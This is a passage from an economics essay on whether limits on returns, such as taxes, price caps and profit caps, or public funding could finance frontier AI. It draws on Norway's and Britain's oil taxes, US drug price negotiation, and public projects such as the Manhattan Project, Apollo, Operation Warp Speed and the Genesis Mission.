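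This is good evidence that limiting one company's control over its inventions can increase invention elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether AT&T would have made the inventions if it had known it would have to give them away, because the free licences covered only patents it already had, and it could still charge reasonable royalties for later ones. Bell Labs kept inventing. In 1969 its researchers began work on the Unix operating system and devised the image sensor that later made digital cameras possible.

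AT&T had few commercial reasons to hurry and was slow to accept inventions that might disturb its network. It spent years trying to stop customers from using the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the telephone to keep conversations private. A regulated AI monopoly might likewise fund excellent research but release its products slowly. People who think frontier AI is moving too fast may see the slow pace as an advantage.

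## Oil taxes and drug prices: limits on returns to risky investment

AT&T could spread the cost of a failed experiment over millions of telephone bills. Oil companies that drill dry holes and drug companies whose compounds fail in trials can't bill customers for those failures, so a few successes have to pay for them. Frontier AI resembles these industries more than it resembles a water company. Governments have limited returns in both oil and drugs, by taxing oil and limiting drug prices.

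### Sharing the losses

Take a venture that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of returning 20. Otherwise it returns nothing. The expected payoff is 2, so the expected net value is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume investors go ahead whenever that value is positive. Several limits then affect the venture as follows:

| | If it succeeds (10%) | If it fails (90%) | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
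| No limit | +19 | −1 | +1.00 |
| 78% tax, with 78% of losses refunded | +4.18 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 78% tax, with no refund | +4.18 | −1 | −0.48 |
| Cap of 12 times the investment | +11 | −1 | +0.20 |
| Cap of 5 times the investment | +4 | −1 | −0.50 |

With the refund, the government is in effect a partner that pays 78% of the cost and takes 78% of the proceeds. The investor risks 0.22 and can expect 0.44 back, so they still expect to double their money. No tax rate below 100% can then turn a good venture into a bad one, whereas without the refund, any rate above about 53% would make this venture a bad one.

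A profit cap resembles the tax without a refund, because it reduces the gains from successful investments without offsetting the losses from failed ones. A generous cap may still leave enough return to attract investors. But although a cap of five times the investment sounds much less severe than a 78% tax on gains alone, it weakens the incentive to invest slightly more here.

The economists Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave argued in 1944 that a tax that shares losses could even encourage risk-taking. With a 78% tax that refunds the same share of losses, a venture that costs 1 puts only 0.22 of the investor's money at risk. An investor willing to risk 1 can therefore back about four and a half such ventures instead of one, which brings the expected gain back to 1. This works only if there are enough good ventures and money is the only scarce resource. An oil company with one experienced drilling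 team would expect to gain 0.22 in the country with the 78% tax, but 0.60 in a country with a 40% tax and similar refunds. The venture is worth doing in both countries, but the company will still send its team to the second one first.

### Norway's 78%

Norway has taxed oil profits at a marginal rate of 78% since 1992, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Norway upstream fiscal summary*. Companies pay the ordinary 22% corporate tax and a special tax of 71.8%. The special tax applies to the profit left after corporate tax, according to International Tax Review's *Norway proposes cash flow tax on petroleum*, so on a profit of 100 a company pays 22 and then 71.8% of the remaining 78, or 56.

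The government wants any project that is profitable before tax to remain profitable after tax, according to Norsk Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*. Companies can therefore set losses on one field against income from another. Since 2022 they have also deducted investment immediately, instead of over several years, when calculating income for the special tax. If a company has no profits to deduct from, the state pays it 71.8% of its losses under the special tax.

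Norway took decades to build these protections. According to *Taxation and investment decisions*, companies gained the right in 2002 to carry losses forward with interest, so deductions kept their value until they were used. In 2005 the state began to refund the tax value of exploration costs to companies without taxable profits. It also refunded the tax value of a company's unused losses when it closed down. These provisions were very unusual internationally, though Alaska once had a refund of its own.

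Sharing losses exposes the public to bad investments. The environmental group Bellona objected to Norway's exploration refund in its *Complaint regarding the Norwegian Petroleum Taxation Act of 1975* (2017), filed with the European authority that enforces state aid rules in Norway. The Norwegian government replied in *Norwegian tax regime for petroleum exploration* (2018) that the refund had to be judged as part of the whole petroleum tax system. If the state takes most of the profit from a discovery, it can reasonably pay most of the cost of exploration, though this won't satisfy anyone who wants less exploration.

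Norway's system has also been stable. KPMG's *A Guide to Norwegian Petroleum Taxation (2011)* (2018) found that neither the high oil prices before mid-2014 nor the steep fall afterwards had led the country to change it. When Norway cut its corporate tax from 28% to 23%, it raised the special tax to keep the total the same.

Companies still invest in Norwegian oil and gas despite a 78% tax rate. Investment rose from roughly 175 billion kroner in 2022 to around 250 billion in 2024, according to Statistics Norway. But part of this increase came from temporary tax relief that Norway introduced in 2020 for projects submitted by the end of 2022, and companies rushed to meet the deadline. So the figures suggest that investors tolerate the high rate but also respond to better terms.

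### Britain's 78%

Britain reached the same headline rate in two and a half years. Its permanent taxes on oil and gas profits add up to 40%. In May 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sent energy prices soaring, the government added a temporary Energy Profits Levy. The OBR's *Oil and gas revenues*, from Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, sets out what happened next:

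| Change | Levy | Total rate | Date the levy would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | December 2025 |
| January 2023 | 35% | 75% | March 2028 |
| Spring 2024 | 35% | 75% | March 2029 |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% | March 2030 |

Tax Journal's *Spring Budget 2024 extension of energy profits levy* (2024) notes that the government had confirmed the 2028 date only months before abandoning it. Britain had also reversed an oil tax change before, raising one of the permanent taxes from 20% to 32% in 2011 and then cutting it in stages to 10% by 2016.

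The levy taxes successful projects, but it also lowers the cost of investing, because companies with enough taxable profit can deduct nearly all their investment in the first year. With an additional allowance, a company investing £100 in 2023 could reduce its tax bill by about £91.40, leaving it to pay about £8.60 itself. CMS's *Autumn Budget 2024* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the government removed the levy's general investment allowance but kept the first-year deduction. The tax rate rose by three percentage points, and the company's own share of the cost rose by over 80%, to about £15.75 for every £100 invested.

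Companies without taxable profits are worse off. Britain doesn't pay them for their losses as Norway does, and these taxes don't let them deduct oil losses from profits outside the industry, or the reverse. They can use their losses only once they earn a profit or find a profitable partner. Several companies with large unused losses have merged with profitable ones, which lets the combined company pay less tax. In a sense, they have arranged some of the loss-sharing that the tax system didn't offer them directly. The OBR expects such mergers to cost the government at least £1.3 billion, according to Money.pl's *Wielka Brytania ma problem* (2026).

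### Why the dates matter

A deduction protects an investor only if the tax rate is similar when the company spends the money and when it earns it back. Consider a field that costs 100 and later brings in 150, and ignore the delay and any extra allowances:

| Tax rate when spending | Tax rate when earning | Cost after tax | Income after tax | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 60 | 90 | 30 |
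| 78% | 78% | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| 40% | 78% | 60 | 33 | −27 |
| 78% | 40% | 22 | 90 | 68 |

A constant 78% tax reduces the gain but leaves investors with the same 50% return on their own money. If the rate rose from 40% to 78% after a company had invested, the company would lose money on a good field. It would keep pumping, since the field still brings in 33, but it might hesitate to develop another. Telephone companies in Argentina faced the same hold-up by government.

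The last row suggests that companies should be eager to invest in Britain now. They can deduct their spending at 78%, while fields that start producing around 2030 would pay 40%, plus a new levy when prices are high. Companies' reluctance may mean they doubt that the rate will fall on schedule, since the government has already postponed the date three times. They may also have too little taxable profit to use the deductions, or nothing worth drilling.

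### What happened to investment in British waters

In 2025 companies drilled no exploration wells in British waters, for the first time since records began in 1964, and only two wells to assess earlier discoveries. Whitfield (2026), in *UK offshore industry calls for policy changes that face market realities*, takes these figures from the trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK). OEUK blames the levy and the lack of new licences, but the cause is less clear than the industry claims.

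Investment and drilling were recovering in 2023, when the total tax rate was already 75%, according to S&P Global's *UK softens North Sea oil and gas tax hike, retaining capex allowance* (2024). The levy therefore didn't stop investment on its own, at least while its allowances were generous. After the changes of late 2024, the OBR assumed that offshore capital spending would be 26% lower over its forecast period and oil production 6.3% lower, Energy Voice reports. The trade body had earlier predicted that investment would fall by 84% over five years, from £14.1 billion to £2.3 billion, in an analysis described in City AM's *Oil and gas windfall tax increase may cost economy £13bn*. It made that forecast before the Budget, when companies still feared losing the first-year deduction as well. Neither figure measures the levy's actual effect, but the OBR had much less reason to exaggerate.

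Geology is one confounder. Britain's fields are old, and their output was falling long before 2022. OEUK argues in its *Business Outlook Report 2026* (2026) that "policy, not geology" is holding back investment. Even if it's right, policy includes more than the levy. The Labour government refused to license new exploration areas, which stops companies from exploring them at any tax rate. Mishra (2026) reports in *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* that the government has now introduced a bill to make the ban law.

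Prices fell back after 2022 while the tax went up, according to World Oil's *Windfall tax stays* (2025), so companies had two reasons to spend less. Then the war in the Middle East pushed fossil-fuel prices up by 83% in the year to September 2026, according to the OBR figure in Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026), which must have made some British projects more attractive despite the levy.

The industry tried to use this moment to get rid of the levy. Rigzone's *UK Oil, Gas Industry Meets with Chancellor* reports that in March 2026 oil companies told the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, they could start extra investment the following year if she replaced the levy early, and that OEUK spoke of up to £50 billion by 2050. She put the plan on hold because of the price spike, according to OGV Energy (2026). The companies might have invested, but they were negotiating over a tax worth billions to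 them.

Rosebank, an oilfield northwest of Shetland, is a more useful case because its developers have already invested in it. They received approval in 2023, when the total tax rate was 75%, and have since spent more than £2 billion, according to UA.News' *UK Parliament receives bill to ban new North Sea licenses*. In January 2025 a court overturned the approval because the environmental assessment hadn't properly covered emissions from burning the oil. The chairman of Ithaca Energy, which owns 20% of the field, said a refusal would probably end the company's investment in Britain. These companies invested despite the high tax, but they might be deterred if they lose permission after spending the money.

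Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Budget 2026* (2026) explains that Britain's October 2026 Budget left the levy's end date unchanged at March 2030. The government had approved the Jackdaw gas field a week before the Budget but had still not decided on Rosebank. When the levy ends, a permanent one will take 35% of revenue above a set price. The thresholds for 2026–27 are $90 a barrel for oil and 90p a therm for gas, according to AGCC's *Government publishes full details of post EPL North Sea tax regime*. With a $90 threshold, a company would owe $7 on a barrel sold for $110.

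The new levy applies to revenue, so the government doesn't share losses, and a company may owe the levy on an expensive field that is losing money. But investors can work out what they'd owe at any price before they invest, which they could never do with the old levy. They may find the trade-off worthwhile if they believe the government won't change the formula.

Norway and Britain now have the same headline tax rate but very different investment records, so investors can learn little from the rate alone. Comparing two countries can't show how much of the difference comes from refunds and stability, particularly when one of them has better geology.

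### How many drugs would lower prices cost?

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so drug companies face odds much like those of the venture in the first table. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act let Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. The lower prices start at least nine years after approval for most pills and thirteen for biologics (drugs made from living cells). Like a profit cap, the act reduces what companies earn from successful drugs and doesn't help pay for the failures.

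Economists disagreed enormously about the effect. They published their best-known estimates in November 2021, for an earlier version of the bill:

| | Drugs lost | Period | Approximate share of new drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | 10 | 30 years | Under 1% |
| Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie | 135 | To 2039 | 17% |

The shares are percentages of the roughly 1,300 new drugs the CBO expected over 30 years. The final act penalised companies for raising Medicare prices faster than inflation, but left out the earlier bill's similar penalty for prices charged to private insurers. The CBO estimated that the act as passed would lead to 13 fewer drugs over 30 years, or 1%, with only one of them lost in the first decade.

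Philipson and Durie, at the University of Chicago, estimated that the bill would reduce the industry's revenue by 12% and its research spending by 18.5%. Each 1% of lost revenue would therefore reduce research spending by about 1.5%, a ratio economists call an elasticity. They assumed that the number of new drugs would fall in proportion to research spending.

The CBO instead simulated companies' decisions about individual drugs. At each stage of testing, a company compares what it still has to spend with what it expects to earn. A working paper by the CBO's Christopher Adams and Evan Herrnstadt (2021) illustrated the model with a policy that lowered expected returns by 15–25% on the most lucrative fifth of drugs. In the simulation, the number of new drugs fell by only 0.5% in the first decade but by 8% in the third.

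The slow start makes sense because a company with a drug in late trials has already spent much of the drug's cost. If it has spent 600 of an expected 1,000 and the drug should bring in 1,200, it will finish the trials even if a new law lowers the expected revenue to 500, since it has only 400 left to pay. It would not have started if it had expected 500 from the beginning. Philipson and Durie's method doesn't follow drugs through these stages, so the losses it estimates come much sooner.

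Their approach also has some merit. A company that pays for research out of current profits may have to cut good projects when its income falls, because outside investors can't judge those projects and won't replace the money. A model that only compares each drug's costs with its expected earnings leaves out this effect.

Responsiveness, however, explains only part of the roughly twentyfold gap between the two estimates of lost drugs. Measured against the drugs it affects, the CBO's illustration implies a long-run elasticity of around 0.4, nearly a quarter of Philipson and Durie's. Much of the rest must come from the CBO expecting companies to lose far less money. Medicare negotiates prices for a limited number of drugs, late in their lives, and a dollar earned nine years after approval is worth only 42 cents at approval to a company that could earn 10% a year elsewhere.

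### What past changes in the market suggest

Earlier research doesn't settle who was right about how strongly drug development responds to revenue. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, studied what happened as ageing American baby boomers made some patient groups grow and others shrink. They found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used worldwide data and found an increase of only 0.23%. A 12% fall in revenue would mean roughly 40% fewer new drugs by the first estimate and about 3% fewer by the second.

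Both studies compare different kinds of drug, which may make companies look more responsive than they are. If more people need heart drugs and fewer need acne drugs, a company can move its chemists from one to the other. The number of heart drugs will then rise a lot, even though the company does no more research than before. A price limit on all drugs leaves the company with fewer attractive projects to move its chemists to. OpenAI's profit caps raised the same problem, since money that moved from OpenAI to a rival was still funding AI.

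The estimates also describe average changes, whereas a limit on prices or profits mostly affects the biggest successes. Some of those projects would have gone ahead for a much smaller return. But if investors were relying on a few huge successes to cover their losses, as the calculation with OpenAI's caps showed, limiting those successes could remove much of their expected return.

### Since the act passed

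The first negotiated prices, for ten drugs, took effect in January 2026. It is far too early to count the drugs that companies did not develop because of the act. American regulators approved 37 new drugs in 2022 and 50 in 2024, but companies had begun work on nearly all of these long before the act.

Companies can adjust trials of drugs already on sale more quickly. They often test an approved cancer drug against other cancers, and the act gives them less time to profit from what they find. Hanke Zheng, Julie Patterson and Jonathan Campbell (2025) found that the monthly number of new company-sponsored trials of this kind fell by about 38% after the act passed. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, so they had an interest in the answer.

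The result fits the theory, and it at least measures something companies did. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and the pandemic boom in drug research ended, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the act. President Trump's demands in 2025 that companies match lower foreign prices will make later years even harder to interpret. Even a real fall of 38% in follow-up trials wouldn't mean 38% fewer new drugs, because a company can drop a follow-up trial of an old drug and still develop the next one.

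Congress loosened the act in July 2025 by exempting more drugs for rare diseases. These drugs have small markets and might be among the first that companies abandon.

### Limits on AI companies

A tax on AI profits would deter investors least if the government also shared their losses, but existing tax rules do this unevenly. If Alphabet loses a billion dollars on a failed model, it can deduct the loss from its advertising profits and save $210 million in federal tax. A developer with no profits can only carry the loss forward, which saves it tax only if it later makes a profit. A steep tax on AI profits would therefore burden young companies more than Alphabet or Microsoft, and might push them to merge, as in the North Sea.

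Refunds would fix this at considerable public expense. At Norway's rate for the special tax, a developer that lost $20 billion in a year would receive about $14 billion from the government. Voters might object to giving an AI company that much, and people worried about a race to build dangerous models certainly would. If the government won't share the losses, it has to let investors keep more of the gains, through a lower tax rate or a higher cap.

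The government also has to keep its promises for as long as investors need to earn their money back. That may be easier with AI than with oil, because chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, while an oilfield can produce for decades. A limit that starts nine years after a model's release, like Medicare's prices for pills, would cost its developer almost nothing. A limit on the whole company would cost more, because investors expect most of their return from models that don't exist yet.

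Whether investors can avoid a limit by going abroad depends on what the limit applies to. An oil company can avoid Britain's levy by drilling in another country. The act that sets Medicare's prices applies to drugs sold in the United States wherever they are developed, so a drug company can't avoid those prices by moving its laboratories to Switzerland. A limit on what AI companies earn from American customers would likewise apply wherever the developer was based. Investors would have less reason to prefer a foreign developer, although they could still invest in something other than AI.

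## Publicly funded projects as an alternative to private finance

If a limit on returns drove investors away from AI, governments could supply the missing money. They have paid for atomic bombs, moon landings and the world's largest particle accelerator without offering anyone a share of the profits, so the source premise that governments won't provide such funding can't be true of expensive technology in general. It might still be true of frontier AI, where the sums are much larger.

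### What the largest projects cost

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme landed people on the moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives the figures in the first two rows below. The Human Genome Project, which worked out the sequence of human DNA, and the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, cost far less:

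| | Cost | Years | Largest yearly share of GDP | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | 1942–46 | 0.4% | US Army |
| Apollo | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | 1960–73 | 0.4% | NASA |
| Human Genome Project | $3.8 billion (US spending only) | 1988–2003 | 0.004% | US government agencies, with foreign partners |
| Large Hadron Collider | 6.5 billion Swiss francs to build | 1994–2008 | 0.006% | CERN's member states |
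| Four largest AI spenders | $720–740 billion | 2026 alone | 2.3% | The companies |

The GDP shares for the genome project and the collider are rough estimates. According to the Department of Energy's *human genome project budget*, American spending on the genome peaked at $437 million in 2003, when American GDP was about $11.5 trillion. CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, spent about 1.1 billion Swiss francs a year on it from 2009 to 2012. Its members, who contribute in proportion to their GDP, had a combined GDP of around 18 trillion francs at the time. Cid Vidal's *CERN Budget* notes that English Premier League clubs spent €2.2 billion on players in the summer of 2022, nearly twice CERN's annual budget.

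For AI, the calculation uses the middle of the four companies' planned capital spending and an American GDP of about $32 trillion:

$730 billion / $32,000 billion = 2.3%

This share of GDP is nearly six times the peak for either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The real gap is smaller because the companies build some of their data centres abroad and use some for ordinary cloud computing. But if only half the money went on AI in the United States, that half would still be 1.1% of GDP.

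A programme as large as Apollo at its peak would cost about $128 billion a year today. If a limit on returns drove away $100 billion of private money, such a programme could replace all of it. If the limit drove away half of the $730 billion, it could replace about a third of the loss. It could also easily fund one frontier developer, since the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised in total by June 2026 equals about thirteen months of the programme's spending. So a rich government could afford to build frontier AI, though probably not to match the whole industry.

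A government funding frontier AI wouldn't have to employ all the researchers itself. In 1965 private contractors employed about 90% of the people working on NASA's programmes, according to Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), while NASA decided what they should build. In the Manhattan Project, the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the material for the bombs, took around 80% of the money, while the laboratory at Los Alamos took 4%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. Most AI spending also goes on buildings and machines, which governments know how to buy.

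### DuPont's one-dollar fee

In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the chemical company DuPont to take charge of making plutonium. DuPont had good reasons to refuse, since it had never built anything like a nuclear reactor and the project would take engineers it badly needed elsewhere. After studying the research for a week, its experts thought that regular production might be possible in 1945 but that the odds were poor.

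DuPont accepted anyway, under a contract that paid its costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Any profit would go back to the government, which would also own any patents. DuPont then designed, built and ran the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in Washington state. Hanford was the largest single construction project of the war.

DuPont, one of the largest companies in America, did extremely difficult and risky plutonium work for a fee of one dollar. It supplied the skill and staff, while the government supplied the capital, so the project didn't depend on private investors. The contract supports the case for public funding because it shows that a private company may build without profit when somebody else pays. It is weaker evidence against the return premise, since we can learn little from it about whether investors would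 accept a profit cap.

The circumstances were also unusual. Groves told DuPont that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid being accused of profiteering again. The government promised to cover any losses or liabilities, and that promise lasted long after the war. People who lived downwind of Hanford later sued the contractors over its radiation, and The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford* reports that taxpayers have paid the companies' legal bills. A similar promise to an AI company would remove one of its main financial reasons to be careful.

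After the war ended, DuPont asked Groves in September 1945 to find a replacement, and it refused to stay beyond October 1946 despite a plea from the Secretary of War. An AI programme that relied on the same sense of duty might struggle to keep companies for a decade of peacetime work.

The case also gives the control premise some support. DuPont gave up profit and ownership but insisted from the start on complete control of the plutonium work, and the university scientists who had begun the research had to accept a subordinate role. When the government asked it to build more reactors in 1950, DuPont again demanded full responsibility. But DuPont wanted authority over engineering, while the president and the Army decided whether to build the bomb and what to do with it. Founders would keep much the same authority as DuPont if trustees decided only on releases.

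### Warp Speed and shared risk

The American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. It committed more than $10 billion to several competing vaccines, but the companies kept control of their products and the profits from them.

The main difficulty was timing, because a company normally waits for trial results before it builds a large factory that may be useless if the vaccine fails. Suppose the factory costs 100, the vaccine has a 50% chance of success, and success would bring in 180. The expected payoff is 90, so a company that requires a 10% expected return, or 110, will wait. If the government pays 40 of the cost, the company invests only 60 and requires an expected payoff of 66, so it will build at once.

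The American government gave Moderna nearly $1 billion to develop its Covid-19 vaccine and about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Pfizer refused American development money but accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to spare his scientists the bureaucracy of public funding. At least one company, then, turned down public money partly to avoid losing some control, though Pfizer was rich enough to do without it.

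Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the programme began. Other candidates came much later or never reached American patients, so the government paid for some failures, as anyone backing several risky projects should expect. It also gave manufacturers broad legal protection against injury claims.

Moderna earned about $12 billion in profit in 2021, and the government had not asked for a share. In the example, a contribution of 19 would have been enough to make the company build, so much of a contribution of 40 is rent. Overpaying was sensible in a pandemic, when a month of haggling could have led to thousands of deaths. A government funding AI would usually have time to ask for something in return, such as warrants or a say over safety.

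### What public research has achieved

Public projects could finance AI and still be a poor use of money. The evidence on their economic results is mixed, and much of the disagreement is about what kind of research the government funded.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised much of America's wartime science. The places that received more of this money developed clusters of technology companies, with more new firms and more high-tech jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. This is good evidence that an urgent, practical programme can have lasting benefits. The gain to the whole country is harder to estimate, because some of the inventors and companies in a successful cluster might otherwise have prospered elsewhere.

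The results for the space race are less impressive. To avoid crediting NASA with growth that would have happened anyway, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet technology to identify the skills a space programme needed, then tracked the American industries and counties that already had those skills before Sputnik. *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that companies in these places grew by 35–50%, but that neighbouring industries and counties gained little and productivity hardly rose.

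In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimate that each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with the 60–80 cents that Florida State University (2026) gives as typical of government spending. The exact figure deserves some caution because their 2023 draft put it at $1.60, but both versions reach the same main conclusion, that Apollo had no unusual effect on wider growth. Kantor thinks this is because Apollo mostly combined existing ideas. Whalley adds that people should judge such a programme by how much they value its mission, which in Apollo's case succeeded.

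*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) finds much better results for public research as a whole. It tracks productivity after changes Congress made to research budgets since the Second World War, using only changes that were not responses to the state of the economy. After an increase in civilian research funding, productivity rose slowly, with the clearest gains after eight to fifteen years. The latest version of the paper estimates an annual return of 140–210%.

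A return that high sounds implausible, but the arithmetic is fairly simple. The stock of knowledge and software from civilian public research has averaged 3.9% of GDP. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% increase in this stock raises business output by about 0.06%. The increase costs 0.039% of GDP, so each extra dollar adds roughly

0.06 / 0.039 = $1.50 a year

The stock is small, so a slight effect on the whole economy implies a very large return per dollar. A small error in the 0.06 would therefore greatly change the estimated return. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* argues that returns this high are broadly consistent with other research.

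NASA accounted for most of the extra civilian money in these budget changes, which is hard to reconcile with Kantor and Whalley's findings. One possible explanation is that they compared counties, so a discovery that helped every county equally would not show up in their results. Another is that the rest of the money, which went more to health and basic science, produced most of the benefit. Kantor and Whalley also left out NASA's spending at universities and at its own research centres.

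Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence of lasting gains from defence research. Much of it is secret, and a larger share goes to developing particular products than in non-defence research. A classified government project to build the most capable AI model would have both features, so the 140–210% estimate would be a poor guide to its economic return. Open public research on AI, including safety research, looks more like the kind that has produced lasting gains. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that public research tends to increase private research spending slightly, so public money may add to private investment rather than replace it.

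### A public and a private genome

In the late 1990s, a public project and a private company, Celera, raced to sequence the human genome. The public project had begun in 1990 and published its data within a day of producing them. Celera, founded in 1998, sold access to its data and required other companies to get a licence to use the data in products. Celera could charge for a gene only until the public project had sequenced that gene too, which took at most two years.

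Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, examined how Celera's private control of genes affected later work. Celera held rights over 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to human traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. This gap may partly reflect the public project reaching the more promising genes first. Williams therefore also compared the same genes before and after Celera lost its rights, and compared genes Celera had held for longer with those it had held for less time. She concluded that Celera's rights reduced later research and products by 20–30%.

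Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation* and found that patents had no important effect on later work. Whether private ownership holds other researchers back therefore depends on the kind of right a company holds.

Celera may also have done some good by pushing the public project to finish sooner. A few months after Celera was founded, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and promised an early draft. It met the new date. The *Human Genome Project FAQ* from NHGRI, the American institute that led the work, puts the cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, below the original estimate of $3 billion. As Williams points out, society could have gained from Celera's arrival while losing from its restrictions, in which case the government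 might have done best to pay Celera a lump sum and release its data.

### Overruns and cancellations

The genome project cost less than planned, which is unusual. In *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* (2014), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg reports that about nine in ten very large projects go over budget. The Manhattan Project was first estimated at $148 million and eventually cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much.

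Flyvbjerg doesn't blame government alone. The privately financed Channel Tunnel cost about 80% more to build than planned. Large projects go wrong for reasons that affect both public and private owners, such as optimistic forecasts and untried designs. But private investors eventually stop paying for a failure, as Thames Water's shareholders did, whereas a government may keep paying to avoid embarrassment.

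Governments can also cut funding too soon. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that would have been larger than CERN's, after the United States had spent about $2 billion on it. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from 4.4% in 1966 to less than 2% in 1970, although it had just reached the moon. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research after the 1973 oil crisis also rose rapidly and then fell rapidly.

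The Large Hadron Collider survived partly because CERN's member states had committed themselves by treaty, so no single parliament could cancel it. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* describes how Japan, the United States, India and others added money that sped up the work. But an AI project that moved as slowly as the collider would be obsolete before it opened. Scientists started thinking about the collider in the early 1980s, CERN's member states approved it in 1994, and it first ran in 2008.

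### Choosing what to build

Public projects have done best when success was easy to recognize. The Manhattan Project had to produce a working bomb and Apollo had to bring astronauts back from the moon, and the government was the only customer for both. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with energy research, which was supposed to produce clean, cheap, secure power that private companies would want to buy. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

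Frontier AI is more like energy in this respect. Its developers want to sell it to millions of customers with different needs, and there is no agreed test of when artificial general intelligence has arrived. A government laboratory could aim for a particular use, such as drug discovery, but it would know less about whether anyone wanted the result than a company selling to hospitals would.

Publicly funded projects also risk committing to one design too early. The Human Brain Project set out to simulate the whole human brain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it spent €1 billion over ten years and advanced neuroscience but missed that goal, as expected by critics who thought the technology was nowhere near ready. Private investors make similar mistakes, but different investors usually back different designs at the same time, and a founder rejected by one can ask another.

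A public project can also try several approaches at once if it pays for the duplication. The Manhattan Project developed both uranium and plutonium bombs because nobody knew which would work, and Operation Warp Speed backed several vaccines. In both cases, an emergency justified the waste. Without one, a politician may struggle to justify funding three versions of the same model when the government expects to abandon two.

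### The danger of state control

Government ownership would replace the concentrated power of shareholders with that of the state. A government already controls the police and army and, unlike a private company, writes the laws it has to obey. If it also owned the most capable AI, it could use that AI to watch its citizens or fight wars.

The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging example of public oversight. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project or visiting its sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while they "remained completely in the dark" about the project. Secrecy was easier to defend in wartime, but a government that saw AI as a race with a rival power would defend it the same way.

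CERN shows that shared control is possible. Its member states govern it together, so no single government can direct the collider to its own ends, and CERN publishes its results. But the member states didn't expect the collider to give them a military advantage, and governments might be much less willing to share control of a technology with obvious military uses.

A government and a private company can also become too close without any change of ownership. If the government pays for the company's computers, protects it from lawsuits and is its largest customer, shareholders and voters may both have little control over what the two do together.

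### What governments are paying for now

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The administration compared it to the Manhattan Project. In July 2026 more than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

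The $5 billion total includes research grants, invitations to apply for grants, scientific data and the use of existing facilities, so it is not all new cash. The Energy Department has separately announced much smaller sums. It put $320 million into early projects in December 2025 and offered another $293 million a few months later, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. In October 2026 it awarded $159 million to larger projects and $96 million to early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). These sums may overlap, and the October figures count money awarded rather than spent. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year.

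The four largest AI spenders together spend about $2 billion a day, so they would spend the $5 billion in two and a half days. As a share of GDP, the $5 billion is about one twenty-fifth of what Apollo received in its peak year.

The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress refused, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft in November allowed about $468 million for related work across three offices, less than the companies spend in six hours. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, said it was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

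Meanwhile, the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion for 2027 (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Congress may reject this cut too, but it is almost as large as everything the agencies have committed to Genesis. Even a government that considers AI a national priority may therefore not increase public research funding overall.

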